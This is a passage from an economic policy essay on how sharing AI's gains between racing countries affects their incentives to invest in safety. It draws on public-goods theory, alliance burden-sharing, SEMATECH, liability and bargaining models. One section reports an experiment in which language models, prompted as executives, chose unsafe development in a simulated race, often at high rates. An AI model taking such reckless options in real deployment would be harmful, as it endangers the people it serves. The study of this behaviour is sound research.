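But the two limits are close together, and small changes in the numbers can reverse the result. If each unit cuts the risk by 2 points, the leader pays at any share below 50 per cent, and a share between 34 and 50 per cent meets both aims. If each unit cuts it by 1.2 points, the leader's limit falls to 17 per cent. A country's first safety measures are probably its most effective, so a leader that gave up 34 per cent of the prize would keep those and drop the ones whose benefits barely exceeded their cost. Sharing is therefore more likely to reduce a safety budget than to eliminate it.

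The example also leaves out what the agreement does not divide. Suppose each country values avoiding a catastrophe at a further 50, for the sake of its own people and the gains that AI brings to everyone. The leader then pays for safety on its own at any share below 83 per cent. The extra 50 also makes cutting corners less attractive, so the share needed to stop it falls from 34 to 19 per cent. Any share between 19 and 83 per cent now meets both aims. The two aims conflict most for governments that care about little except the prize.

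### The follower's stake in safety

What the leader gives up, the follower receives. If a country has a probability p of winning, it can expect to keep

p(1 − L) + (1 − p)L

of the prize. For a country with a 90 per cent chance of winning, raising L from zero to 40 per cent lowers this fraction from 0.90 to 0.58. Its rival's fraction rises from 0.10 to 0.42. The two always add up to 1, so sharing transfers the incentive to protect the prize from one country to the other.

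Two evenly matched countries each expect half the prize at any value of L, so sharing does not change what either gains from safety work that protects both projects, such as published research. But each gains less from making its own project safer, because that work helps only if the project wins, and sharing leaves the winner with less of the prize.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists large shared gains from cooperating, and large shared losses from failing to, among the conditions that help AI companies cooperate on safety. These two conditions give everyone a reason to want safety, but they don't determine who will pay for it.

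### Whose carelessness matters

If only the leading project can cause a catastrophe, extra care by the follower achieves little, because its systems are too weak to do comparable harm. Sharing the gains then shifts incentive to invest in safety from the leader to the follower, which can act on it only by helping to pay for the leader's safety work. If any advanced project can cause a catastrophe, the follower's carelessness is as dangerous as the leader's. Sharing then gives the follower gains to protect, which it would otherwise lack.

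Economists call something a public good if it benefits people whether or not they have paid for it. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels reports that a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice described AI safety as a global public good. They proposed international funds for safety and verification research that would eventually equal a third of AI research and development spending, but they did not propose how countries should divide the cost.

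Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, defined two kinds of public good. The supply of a weakest-link good depends on the smallest contribution, and the supply of a best-shot good depends on the largest. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, applies this distinction to states and calls the best-shot kind "single best efforts".

A method of controlling AI that one laboratory discovers and publishes is a best-shot good, because everyone can use the best method available. Safety is similar if only the leading project is dangerous, since one party's effort decides the outcome. It is a weakest-link good if a catastrophe could start in the least careful project.

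Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, written with computer security in mind, works out who pays in each case. For a best-shot good, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost pays for everything and the others free ride. For a weakest-link good, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level of safety, because nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful party.

A simple example shows how much this matters for benefit sharing. Suppose catastrophe is certain without safety spending, and each unit of safety costs 1 and removes a tenth of the remaining risk. A country that would lose v in a catastrophe keeps buying safety until the risk falls to about 10/v. The leader would lose 100(1 − L) and the follower 100L.

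| Loser's share | Risk if the leader's spending decides | Risk if the least careful project decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 100% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 34% | 15% | 29% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |

An equal split doubles the risk in the first case. In the second, it cuts the risk from 100 to 20 per cent. The two countries would choose the same level if they maximised their joint gains, since both must then pay for every improvement. On these assumptions, mistakenly refusing to share is far worse than mistakenly sharing.

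The last column assumes that the countries reach the best available outcome, but they may not. Each will only match the other's effort, so if each expects the other to spend nothing, neither will spend anything. Varian found that this problem disappears if one party moves first and the other can see what it did. For a best-shot good, moving first can have the opposite effect, because if two countries have similar stakes, the first can commit to spending nothing and leave the other to pay.

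Hirshleifer concluded that people underprovide weakest-link goods less severely than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods more severely. Laboratory results in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly supported this when participants chose one after another. Yet a best-shot good may need no cooperation. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives the example of an asteroid on course for Earth, which a single country would pay to deflect because its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. Dividing the gains from AI makes it less likely that any one country's benefit would exceed the whole cost.

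AI is probably a mixture of the two cases, and the mix depends on the size of the lead. If the follower is only months behind, its systems will soon be as dangerous as the leader's are now, and its stake in safety matters almost as much as the leader's. The argument against sharing is stronger if the leader is years ahead.

### Moral hazard in a joint project

A joint project would not remove the problem, because its members would still divide the gains. They might also be unable to tell how careful each of them had been. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when others bear part of the loss and cannot see what one is doing. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) describes the basic difficulty as paying team members who can observe only the team's total output, not one another's effort.

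No division of the output solves this, because each member has the full incentive to make an effort only if it receives the whole value of what its effort adds. In a team of two, each extra unit of output would require two units of payment. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) argued that an outsider could therefore help by running a scheme in which payments need not equal output. For example, the members might divide the gains if the result reaches a target, while the outsider keeps everything if it falls short. A careless member would then risk losing its whole share.

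Such a scheme would be hard to apply to AI. After a catastrophe there would be no gains left to withhold, so the penalty would have to follow an earlier warning, such as a serious incident or a failed safety test. An outsider that kept the forfeited gains would also profit from failure, so governments would have to trust it not to encourage failure. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) finds that Holmstrom's result holds for members who are indifferent to risk but not generally for those who dislike it. Most governments would presumably dislike a rule that could make them lose their entire share because another country failed.

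### Free riding in military alliances

Military alliances offer some evidence on free riding, because countries have long shared the benefits of defence. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) points out that each member pays the full cost of the forces it adds, while part of the protection goes to its allies. It predicts that alliances will provide too little defence and that large members will pay more than their share. Zeckhauser (2015) explained the second prediction by noting that, other things being equal, a country twice as big benefits twice as much from each unit of protection. Once the large members have bought as much protection as they want, the small ones have little reason to buy more.

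Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by the size of their economies in 1964 and by the percentage of national output they spent on defence. The correlation between the rankings was 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. The United States spent 9.0 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Portugal was an exception, spending 7.7 per cent despite having the second-smallest economy. It was also using its forces against the independence movement in Angola, a purely national aim, and the theory predicts less free riding when spending brings such private benefits.

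In "An Economic Theory of Alliances" (1966), Olson and Zeckhauser found that NATO members with larger national incomes tended to spend a larger share of income on their militaries but a smaller share on the alliance's shared infrastructure, such as pipelines and supply depots. Each member paid an agreed percentage of every addition to this infrastructure. The correlation between national income and the share of income spent on it was −0.54. By their figures for 1960, the United States had 63 per cent of the members' combined income and 74 per cent of their military budgets, but paid only 37 per cent of the infrastructure costs.

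This comparison supports the idea that the payment rule matters, which is also the reasoning behind matched funding for safety research. But it does not isolate the rule's effect, because many of the smaller members had other reasons to contribute. The facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries.

The free riding seen in NATO military budgets in the 1960s did not last either. Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, also compared rankings and found almost no evidence between 1999 and 2009 that rich allies were bearing the defense burden for poor ones. The first such evidence in their period came in 2010.

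In Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of alliances, a member with a very large stake provides most of the protection. If an agreement shared AI's gains equally, no country would have such a stake, but the leader would still have one if it kept most of the gains. Private benefits could make up for some of the lost investment in safety, because a controllable AI system is more useful to the country that built it. Olson and Zeckhauser also suggest that some disunity helps an alliance, since members that distrust one another maintain larger military forces.

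Free riding may also shrink in an emergency. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American mobilisation increasingly protected it, and Hirshleifer noted that people tend to behave unusually unselfishly in disasters. Governments that came to see AI as an immediate threat to their survival might keep paying for safety even when others paid too. But this is only weak support for an agreement that has to work before governments see AI as such a threat.

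### Research spending in SEMATECH

Countries that pool their safety research might spend less because they no longer pay for the same work twice, so lower spending is not always a sign of free riding. SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers, provides some evidence on this, although it worked on manufacturing technology, not safety.

Fourteen companies formed SEMATECH in 1987, and the US government paid about half of its annual budget of roughly $200 million. Each member had to contribute 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. Members could still do any research they wanted on their own.

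Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared two explanations of the consortium's purpose. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, the consortium bound members to do more of the research that benefits other firms, so their total research spending should rise by up to 1 per cent of sales. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, it spared them duplicating one another's work, so their spending should fall. The sharing hypothesis requires a minimum contribution, because otherwise each firm would pay almost nothing and use what the others had paid for.

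Irwin and Klenow's data covered 71 firms between 1970 and 1993, six of them members of the SEMATECH consortium, with 689 annual observations. They allowed for differences between firms and years, each firm's age and its research spending in the previous year. Membership reduced research spending by between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points of sales, relative to firms outside the consortium. They put the reduction at about $300 million a year, or 9 per cent of the industry's research spending. Members' spending still rose from 10.5 to 11.4 per cent of sales after the consortium opened, but non-members' spending rose much more, from 7.4 to 11.3 per cent.

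Irwin and Klenow took the 1.4-point reduction as support for the sharing hypothesis. In their formula, it means that each dollar of SEMATECH research replaced about 9 cents of research at each member, or $1.20 across all 14. The members could have made that saving without learning any less.

In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang found serious problems with the estimates. When they reanalyzed the original data, one of the published reductions shrank from 1.04 percentage points to 0.01. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making or designing chips. The margins of error remained wide even after they added 46 firms and five more years of data. They concluded that SEMATECH seemed to have reduced members' research spending "somewhat", but that this revealed little about the kind of research it did.

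Neither study could measure whether members ended up with less useful knowledge. Irwin and Klenow's productivity estimates were too imprecise to tell. Members' profits rose by 5 to 7 per cent of sales relative to other firms, several times the estimated saving on research, so something else was probably affecting profits too. The best evidence that the research was useful is that members kept funding it after the government subsidy ended in 1996, and contributed more than before.

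The theory Flamm and Wang review suggests that how members fund joint research matters more than whether total spending falls. Of the arrangements they compare, a joint venture produces the least useful research when each firm chooses its own contribution, and the most when the firms commit to a jointly chosen budget. If that also holds for countries, a shared safety institute with voluntary contributions could be worse than separate national programmes.

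Countries can avoid duplicating only part of their safety investment in this way. Two countries do not both need to discover the same method of detecting deception in an AI system, though having two teams check it may be worth the cost. But each country needs to test its own systems and delay the ones that fail, because one country's tests do not make another's systems safe. A fall in research spending after an agreement could therefore be harmless, while an equal fall in spending on testing would reduce protection.

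SEMATECH also tried to prevent free riding. Under a rule it later dropped, equipment makers that had developed products with its help had to wait a year before selling them to non-members. A safety agreement should not copy this rule, because withholding a safety method from a country outside the agreement would punish that country for not paying but also raise the risk to every member.

### Charging for added risk

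An agreement could instead make countries pay for the risks they create. Varian showed that if safety depends on the parties' combined effort, a fine equal to the others' losses gives the right incentive to whichever party can reduce the risk at the lowest cost. If safety is a weakest-link good, meaning that it depends on the party making the least effort, the rule must set a standard of care and penalise only those who fall below it. Under a rule that only required compensation, a party that expected to be compensated in full would have no reason to be careful itself. Nobody could collect fines or compensation after an AI catastrophe, however, so countries would have to be charged beforehand.

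Kapelko (2026) proposes such a charge in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*. An intermediary would arrange for AI companies to share computing power, data and discoveries, take a fee from each deal and spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. The fee is Pigouvian, meaning it equals the harm the deal does to others. It addresses the same neglect of others' losses that underlies Gan's hazard externality.

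In Kapelko's model, cooperation without a fee is harmful because it brings deployment forward and leaves less time for safety research. After τ years of research, the probability that a system is safe is

1 − e^(−λτ),

where λ is the rate at which researchers learn how to make it safe. If λ is 0.2 a year, ten years of research leave a 13.5 per cent risk of catastrophe and nine years leave 16.5 per cent. If a catastrophe would cost 100, a deal that brings deployment forward by a year adds about 3 to the expected damage, and the fee should be about 3. This argument applies to agreements that share computing power or technology. An agreement to pay out money after the race would not speed up deployment in the same way.

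The fund then raises λ, which makes a premature launch less likely to end in disaster. Kapelko compares two thresholds for the system's value, the one at which competition pushes a company to launch and the higher one at which launching is worth the risk. If a launch costs 10, a catastrophe costs 100, the risk is 20 per cent and the follower gets nothing, these thresholds are 12.5 and 37.5. If the follower gets 20 per cent of the gains, the two thresholds meet once safety research has cut the risk to 3.3 per cent. If it gets 34 per cent, cutting the risk to 10.6 per cent is enough. In this model, sharing the gains means less safety research is needed to prevent a reckless launch.

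The scheme depends on spending the money well. If much of the funded research also makes AI more capable, the fund accelerates the race it is supposed to slow, and Kapelko shows that beyond a certain point no extra funding can compensate. Even if none of the research makes AI more capable, doubling the number of deals shortens the time to close the gap by only about 30 per cent when safety research starts slowly. There is also no accepted way to measure the damage on which the fee depends, a problem Kapelko compares to estimating the social cost of carbon.

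Companies might also avoid the fee by dealing with one another directly. Kapelko expects this to be rare because direct deals are expensive to negotiate and the intermediary can exclude anyone it catches. But the fee rises with the danger, so companies are most tempted to avoid it on the most dangerous deals. If a deal adds 3 to the expected damage and costs only 1 to arrange privately, the companies save 2 by avoiding the intermediary.

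Governments could ignore a voluntary intermediary. Kapelko replies that export controls and political rivalry already prevent the American and Chinese governments from cooperating on AI development, so they have no joint gains to hide from the intermediary. An agreement to share computing power or technology would create such gains, and its terms could include the fee from the start.

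## What predictable gains do to caution

Gains from AI are predictable if a country can foresee their size and division when it decides how much to invest in safety. An agreement to share the gains can make them more predictable by setting out roughly how much each country will receive, and when. Predictable gains can make a country more careful or leave its behaviour unchanged. A country with more to lose has reason to invest more in safety (the stake effect), and a country that is sure of a share has less reason to gamble when it is behind (the security effect). But a payment that arrives whatever the country does, or before the danger has passed, gives it no new reason to be careful (the insurance effect).

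### More to lose

If a country's share of the gains is worth 50, cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth 0.5 to it. If the share is worth 100, the same cut is worth 1. A safety measure that costs 0.7 per point of risk removed is therefore worth funding for the country with 100 but not for the country with 50.

How much this matters depends on what else the country would lose. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5 per cent of national output a year on reducing it could be worthwhile, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones models, spending at least 1 per cent a year is worthwhile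 even ignoring the welfare of future generations.

Suppose an agreement gives each citizen AI gains worth $100,000. Removing a percentage point of risk then protects another $1,000 per person, which adds only 1 per cent to the value of removing it. The stake effect would therefore barely matter to a government that accepted Jones's figures. Few governments seem to accept them, since 1 per cent of American output is about $300 billion a year, some 30,000 times CAISI's budget. Governments may doubt that the risk is real or that money would reduce it, and in either case a larger share of the gains would do little to change their minds. The effect is probably stronger in poorer countries, where a share could be worth many times current income.

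The effect of predictable gains on caution also depends on whether safety requires money or time. If it requires a fixed sum, doubling a country's gains doubles what it will pay. If it requires time, doubling the gains also doubles the expected loss from delay, because the country risks losing a prize twice as large. In Gan's model of three racing firms, multiplying all the gains by ten leaves the pace of the race unchanged, because only the prize's share of the total value matters. Doubling only the part that each firm keeps whoever wins lowers the threshold for accepting a month's delay from 8.3 to about 5.8 per cent, while doubling only the prize raises it to about 10.8 per cent. So a larger assured share should encourage patience, but a general rise in the value of AI should not.

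A promised share of future gains is worth less to a country that other countries' mistakes could destroy. If rivals' projects carry a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe that the country cannot affect, a share of 50 has an expected value of only 30, and removing a percentage point of the country's own risk is worth 0.3 instead of 0.5. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) similarly argues that people have less reason to invest in later benefits they may not live to enjoy. Concern for their children largely offsets this when only their own lives are at risk, but not when the risk is extinction. A promised share of distant gains may therefore encourage caution most in countries that already expect to survive.

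### When a bigger catastrophe does not deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) raises a more basic problem for the stake effect. In Tan's model, two countries are already racing, and each must decide whether to launch AGI first or let the other do so. The leader bears the cost of launching. The two countries divide the gains if the system is safe and suffer the same loss if it is not. Because a country suffers that loss whether it leads or follows, the loss does not affect its choice between the two.

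In the example used earlier for Kapelko's model, launching costs 10, a catastrophe costs 100, the risk is 20 per cent and the follower gets nothing. Competition pushes a country to launch once a safe system is worth 10 / 0.8 = 12.5, but launching is worth the risk only above (10 + 0.2 × 100) / 0.8 = 37.5. Between these values, a country launches although it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If a catastrophe costs 1,000 instead of 100, the second threshold rises to 262.5 but the first stays at 12.5, so the worse catastrophe deters no launches and makes more of them irrational.

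In this model, giving the follower part of the gains raises the first threshold solely by making following more attractive. At a share of 40 per cent, the suicide region disappears and both thresholds equal 62.5, the value at which a planner who counted both countries' losses would launch. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000, the share needed to eliminate the region rises to 49 per cent.

The loss cancels out only if one country's restraint would lead the other to launch an equally dangerous system. If holding back means that nobody launches, the whole loss counts against launching. That is why Tan's result differs from the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, in which acceleration adds to the risk and a large enough loss makes mutual restraint stable. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the RAND model describes a choice before the race begins and Tan's describes the final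 decision to deploy. The cancellation applies only to the choice of who launches, so a country in Tan's model that can still make its own system safer has reason to do so, and a larger stake strengthens that reason.

Having more to lose can even lead countries to launch sooner if each thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a country believes that its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75 per cent chance. Launching first would then seem to cut the risk by 5 percentage points, which is worth 5 if a catastrophe means a loss of 100. The country's launch threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If a catastrophe means a loss of 200, the threshold falls to zero, and the country launches first however little it expects to gain. Tan cites the heads of several AI companies who have justified joining the race with similar reasoning. An agreement that gives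 countries more to lose should therefore also give each party reason to trust the others' safety work.

### Gambling from behind

The security effect is clearest in a country that is losing. Suppose that if the country is careful, it has a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and, provided there is no catastrophe, a 10 per cent chance of winning a prize of 100. Gambling raises the risk to 40 per cent and the chance of winning, on the same condition, to 30 per cent. Without sharing, the expected value of care is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and that of gambling is 0.6 × 30 = 18. Gambling is better for the country despite the much higher risk because it has so little to lose.

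With a loser's share of 30 per cent, care is worth 30.6 and the gamble is worth 25.2. The security effect reduces the expected gain from better odds from 12 to 4.8, because winning is now worth only 40 more than losing, instead of 100. The stake effect increases the expected loss due to the extra risk from 3 to 10.2, because the careful country can now expect to hold 34 if there is no catastrophe, instead of 10. The country stops gaining from the gamble once the loser's share reaches about 19 per cent.

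Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, found a similar conflict in a model where developers gradually copy whichever strategy is doing best. Unsafe developers move one and a half times as fast as safe ones but may lose everything in a setback. When a large prize is close, everyone is better off with safe development if the risk of a setback is above 33 per cent, but developers settle on it only if the risk is above 78 per cent. Between those figures, an unsafe developer that escapes a setback beats a safe one to the whole prize.

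In that model, the loser gets none of the final prize. If the formula is extended so that a successful winner gives the loser a quarter of the prize, the upper figure falls from 78 to 67 per cent. With an equal split, it falls to 33 per cent and the conflict disappears. When the prize is far away, everyday earnings matter more than winning it, and safe development can spread even if the winner shares nothing.

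### Up front, after the danger, or for good conduct

So far the losing country has received its share only after the danger has passed. An agreement could instead pay up front or offer conditional benefits, which a country receives only while it meets agreed safety terms. The table compares these contracts for the same losing country. Each offers 40 from an outside fund, on top of anything the country wins in the race. The last column gives the smallest payment that would make care the better choice.

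| When the country receives 40 | Value of care | Value of the gamble | Smallest payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 9 | 18 | – |
| Up front | 49 | 58 | No amount is enough |
| Later, if there is no catastrophe | 45 | 42 | 30 |
| Later, if there is no catastrophe and it met the safety terms | 45 | 18 | 10 |
| The same, but inspectors miss half of all breaches | 45 | 30 | 15 |

The up-front payment adds 40 to both choices, so the gamble is still worth 9 more than care. The payment may persuade a country to sign the agreement, but it gives the country neither a stake in avoiding catastrophe nor, in this calculation, any security against losing. This assumes the country spends the money before a catastrophe can happen. If it saves the money instead, a catastrophe would destroy the savings, so the payment gives it something to protect. If it spends half and saves half, care is worth 47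 and the gamble 50, so the gamble is still better, but only by 3.

Regular instalments fall between the two, because a country can still lose the ones it has not yet received. Suppose the fund pays the 40 in ten instalments of 4. At first the country has 40 to lose and is careful. After three instalments it has only 28 to lose, less than the 30 needed to keep it careful, so gambling becomes worthwhile again. Access to computing power or AI models has the same weakness if the agreement has a fixed end. A country may stop being careful just as its systems become most dangerous, unless the fund holds back most of the payment until the end.

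A payment that depends only on avoiding catastrophe needs no inspectors, but it also goes to a careless country that was lucky or relied on other countries' care. A country whose own conduct hardly affects the risk would receive it without having any reason to change. Paying only the loser adds a security effect by making losing less bad. This cuts the smallest sufficient payment from 30 to 23, or to 19 if the winner has to pay it out of the prize.

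Conditional benefits are the cheapest way to encourage care here, because a country that gambles loses the payment even if there is no catastrophe. This advantage depends on accurate inspection. If inspectors never detected a breach, the payment would have to be 30 again. If they caught every breach but wrongly failed a careful country a quarter of the time, the smallest sufficient payment would rise from 10 to about 13. Countries therefore need to predict the inspectors' verdicts as well as the size of the payment. These examples take that size as given, although in practice countries would bargain over it.

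Theory offers some further support for rewarding conduct. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which careful developers can slow a rival that was unsafe in the previous round or help one that was safe, though doing either also slows them somewhat. Strong enough punishment made safe development win wherever private and collective interests conflict. Where they did not conflict, it could also suppress risks that were worth taking. Rewards did not have this drawback, but they took the form of extra speed, as when developers share knowledge or staff. In a race towards systems that nobody can yet control, rewarding care with speed could undo part of the benefit, an effect that money would not have directly.

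### Diminishing returns to wealth

A guaranteed share is more attractive if each extra unit of wealth is worth less than the one before. Economists often represent this with a utility function, which converts wealth into how much someone values it. Suppose a country's utility is the square root of its gains. A prize of 100 then has a utility of 10, and half the prize has a utility of about 7.1. A guaranteed half is therefore worth as much as a 71 per cent chance of getting everything. A country in an even race, with a 50 per cent chance of winning, would accept a guaranteed quarter of the prize instead.

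This strengthens the security effect. In the earlier corner-cutting example, the share the loser must receive to make care worthwhile falls from 34 to 22 per cent. Money that saves the loser from total defeat is worth more to the loser than to the winner who gives it up.

But diminishing returns weaken the stake effect. Doubling a country's share from 50 to 100 raises its utility by only 41 per cent, so it will give up only 41 per cent more to protect that share. Diminishing returns also give an up-front payment a small security effect. If the losing country already has 40, it gains about 45 per cent less utility from the gamble than it would with nothing. The gamble is still worth taking if the country cares only about the prize, but a country that was close to choosing care for other reasons might now do so.

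The results are sensitive to how quickly the value of extra consumption diminishes. In a simple model by Jones, people with logarithmic utility, for whom each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, would accept large risks for large gains. In an example from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, they accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone for a 50-fold rise in consumption. People become much more cautious when Jones puts an upper limit on utility.

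The same assumption affects the value of a share. Suppose AI could raise a country's consumption 50-fold, and an agreement guarantees the country half of that increase. With logarithmic utility, this guarantee is worth as much as an 83 per cent chance of the whole increase. With one of the bounded functions that Jones considers, it is worth as much as a 98 per cent chance. If AI's gains are that large and governments value them this way, a country that is sure of half has very little more to gain by racing.

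Governments may not value them in this way. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a bounded function to estimate what a benevolent planner would pay for AI safety. The paper acknowledges that this function assumes people's willingness to move consumption between years also reveals how much risk to humanity's survival they would accept. Those attitudes could easily differ. A planner who weighs everyone's welfare is also a poor description of a government competing with a rival.

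### Gains compared with a rival's

Many scholars of international relations argue that states care about their gains relative to their rivals as well as in absolute terms. Additional wealth matters less to a state as it grows richer, but its relative position does not. A country that already has everything its citizens could want may still fear a rival that has slightly more, because the rival could use the difference to threaten it.

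Guaranteeing the loser a share of the gains does less to encourage caution when countries care about staying ahead of their rivals. In the corner-cutting example, with wealth otherwise valued in proportion to its size, the loser's share needed to make care worthwhile rises from 34 to 45 per cent if each country subtracts half of its rival's gains from its own. If each country subtracts all of its rival's gains, only an equal split is enough.

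The stake effect weakens more. If two countries split gains of 100 equally, a country that subtracts half of its rival's gains from its own values the outcome at 25, and cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth 0.25 to it. A purely competitive country, which subtracts all of its rival's gains, values the outcome at zero. It would see no loss in a catastrophe that destroyed both countries' gains, so the agreement would give it no reason for caution. No government is likely to think exactly like this, because it would also lose its own citizens.

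The objection is strongest for military power and weakest for goods such as medicine, where a rival's gain does little harm. An agreement could therefore get more caution from the same spending by sharing gains that voters notice but that have little military value.

### People and language models in the same race

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han is the closest thing to a direct test of how people behave when they fall behind in an AI race. Pairs of participants chose between Safe and faster Unsafe development, and whoever had made more progress at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Only winners or players who tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race.

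Both predictions registered in advance failed. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time whether their maximum risk of a setback was 60 or 90 per cent. The group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which the researchers added after seeing the earlier data, chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. This difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that accounted for earlier play.

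The better-known findings came from exploratory regressions covering 2,888 choices by 338 participants. Among participants who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80 per cent higher if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of regression the researchers had registered in advance.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step ahead of the opponent went with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This association was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the regression left out participants' first choices (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe choices, if anything. Later choices in a race depend on what happened earlier, so these regressions cannot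 show that falling behind caused anyone to take risks.

The rules also gave participants reasons to choose Unsafe other than fear of losing. Unsafe earned 1.4 points more than Safe in every round, whatever the opponent did. Since losers could not suffer a setback, a participant who was far behind had little to lose by taking risks. A country losing an AI race does not have that protection, because a catastrophe would harm it too. Participants could also see each other's progress throughout, and such openness about capabilities can intensify a close race.

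Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same race, each against itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time. People's choices also varied far more from player to player than most models' did.

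The models responded differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when in last place, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 85 per cent of the time in any position. Instructions had a much larger effect. Telling a model to play a risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe choices by between 51 and 98 percentage points. When GPT-5-nano played a risk-seeking executive, it took more risks when leading than when in last place, possibly because taking risks had put it in the lead.

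It is also uncertain whether the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but it updated the state of the game correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. If a simulated government makes such mistakes, its choices are poor evidence of how a real government would weigh a guaranteed share.

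In both experiments, the loser's prize was zero in every race, so the results cannot show whether people or models would take fewer risks if they knew they would receive 20 or 40 points for coming second. A direct test would vary the loser's payment at random, let one player's setback destroy both players' earnings, as an AI catastrophe would, and compare payment up front with payment at the end.

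### Insurance, liability and care

Ordinary risks provide better evidence on the insurance effect. Economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied traffic deaths in American states between 1970 and 1998, when many states made car insurance compulsory or introduced no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability for the accidents they cause. They used changes in compulsory insurance laws to separate the effect of insurance from other differences between states. They found that wider insurance led to more deaths, and that no-fault laws raised deaths by roughly 6 per cent.

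In this case, protection from the cost of an accident makes people only somewhat less careful. Insured drivers still have reason to avoid accidents because they can be injured or lose their licence. Governments would also still have strong reasons to avoid an AI catastrophe, even if an agreement guaranteed them money. But road accidents are frequent, and states may respond differently to a kind of disaster that has never happened.

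A payment's effect on caution also depends on what it insures against. Car insurance covers the harm from careless driving, so it weakens a reason to drive carefully. A loser's share covers the harm from losing the race, so it weakens a country's reason to avoid losing, which is the agreement's purpose. The share would also weaken the country's reason to be careful if it compensated the country for accidents caused by its own AI systems, or if the country could collect it after neglecting safety. Insurers limit carelessness by leaving customers with part of each loss and by charging more to those who have accidents. An AI agreement could similarly hold back part of a country's share until its systems had passed their safety tests.

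Liability works in the opposite direction, by making a careless party pay for harm to others. Tan finds that it can close the suicide region without any sharing if the leader's liability is twice each country's loss. In the example where that loss is 100, a liability of 200 raises the launch threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, as would giving the follower a 40 per cent share. Capping liability at 50 would remove most of this benefit, leaving the threshold at 25.

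Tan argues that liability would deter a reckless launch even though nobody could collect after the worst catastrophes, because the leader cannot know beforehand whether a failure would be survivable, and careful testing reduces both kinds of failure. This is reasonable, but the liability would have to be much larger. If only one catastrophe in four left anyone able to collect, the leader would have to owe 800 instead of 200 to face the same expected penalty. A company would probably go bankrupt before paying that much, and a state with a decisive lead could refuse to pay.

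## Bargaining before an agreement and broken promises after it

An agreement can change how much countries invest in safety before anyone signs it. Countries that expect to bargain over shares and limits want to enter the talks in a strong position, and building more capable AI is an obvious way to do so. Once the agreement is in force, it may depend on the winner keeping promises that nobody can enforce by the time they come due.

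### Capability as a bargaining position

Suppose two countries will divide gains of 100 in proportion to what each has spent on AI capability by the day they sign. If Country 1 spends x and Country 2 spends y, Country 1 ends up with

100x/(x + y) − x.

If both countries have spent 10, one more unit of spending brings Country 1 about 2.4 in extra gains, so it spends more. Country 1's return on an extra unit is 100y/(x + y)², which falls to 1 when each country has spent 25. In equilibrium, each country therefore spends 25 to receive 50, and together they spend half of the gains on positioning. If they had fixed equal shares in advance, neither would spend anything on positioning and each would keep its full 50.

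Any division fixed in advance has this effect, even one that gives 80 to one country and 20 to the other. Fixing only part of the division helps in proportion. If the countries split half the gains equally and divide the other half according to capability, each spends 12.5. The contest becomes more wasteful as more countries join, and five countries would together spend 80 of the 100.

The prospect of talks can also speed up a country that is behind. If the leader has already spent 60 and the follower nothing, the follower does best to spend about 17.5 before signing, which earns it a share of about 22.5. The leader has no reason to spend more.

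Some of this spending would have happened anyway, and capability has other uses. But the extra spending competes with safety work for engineers and computing power and speeds up the development of dangerous systems.

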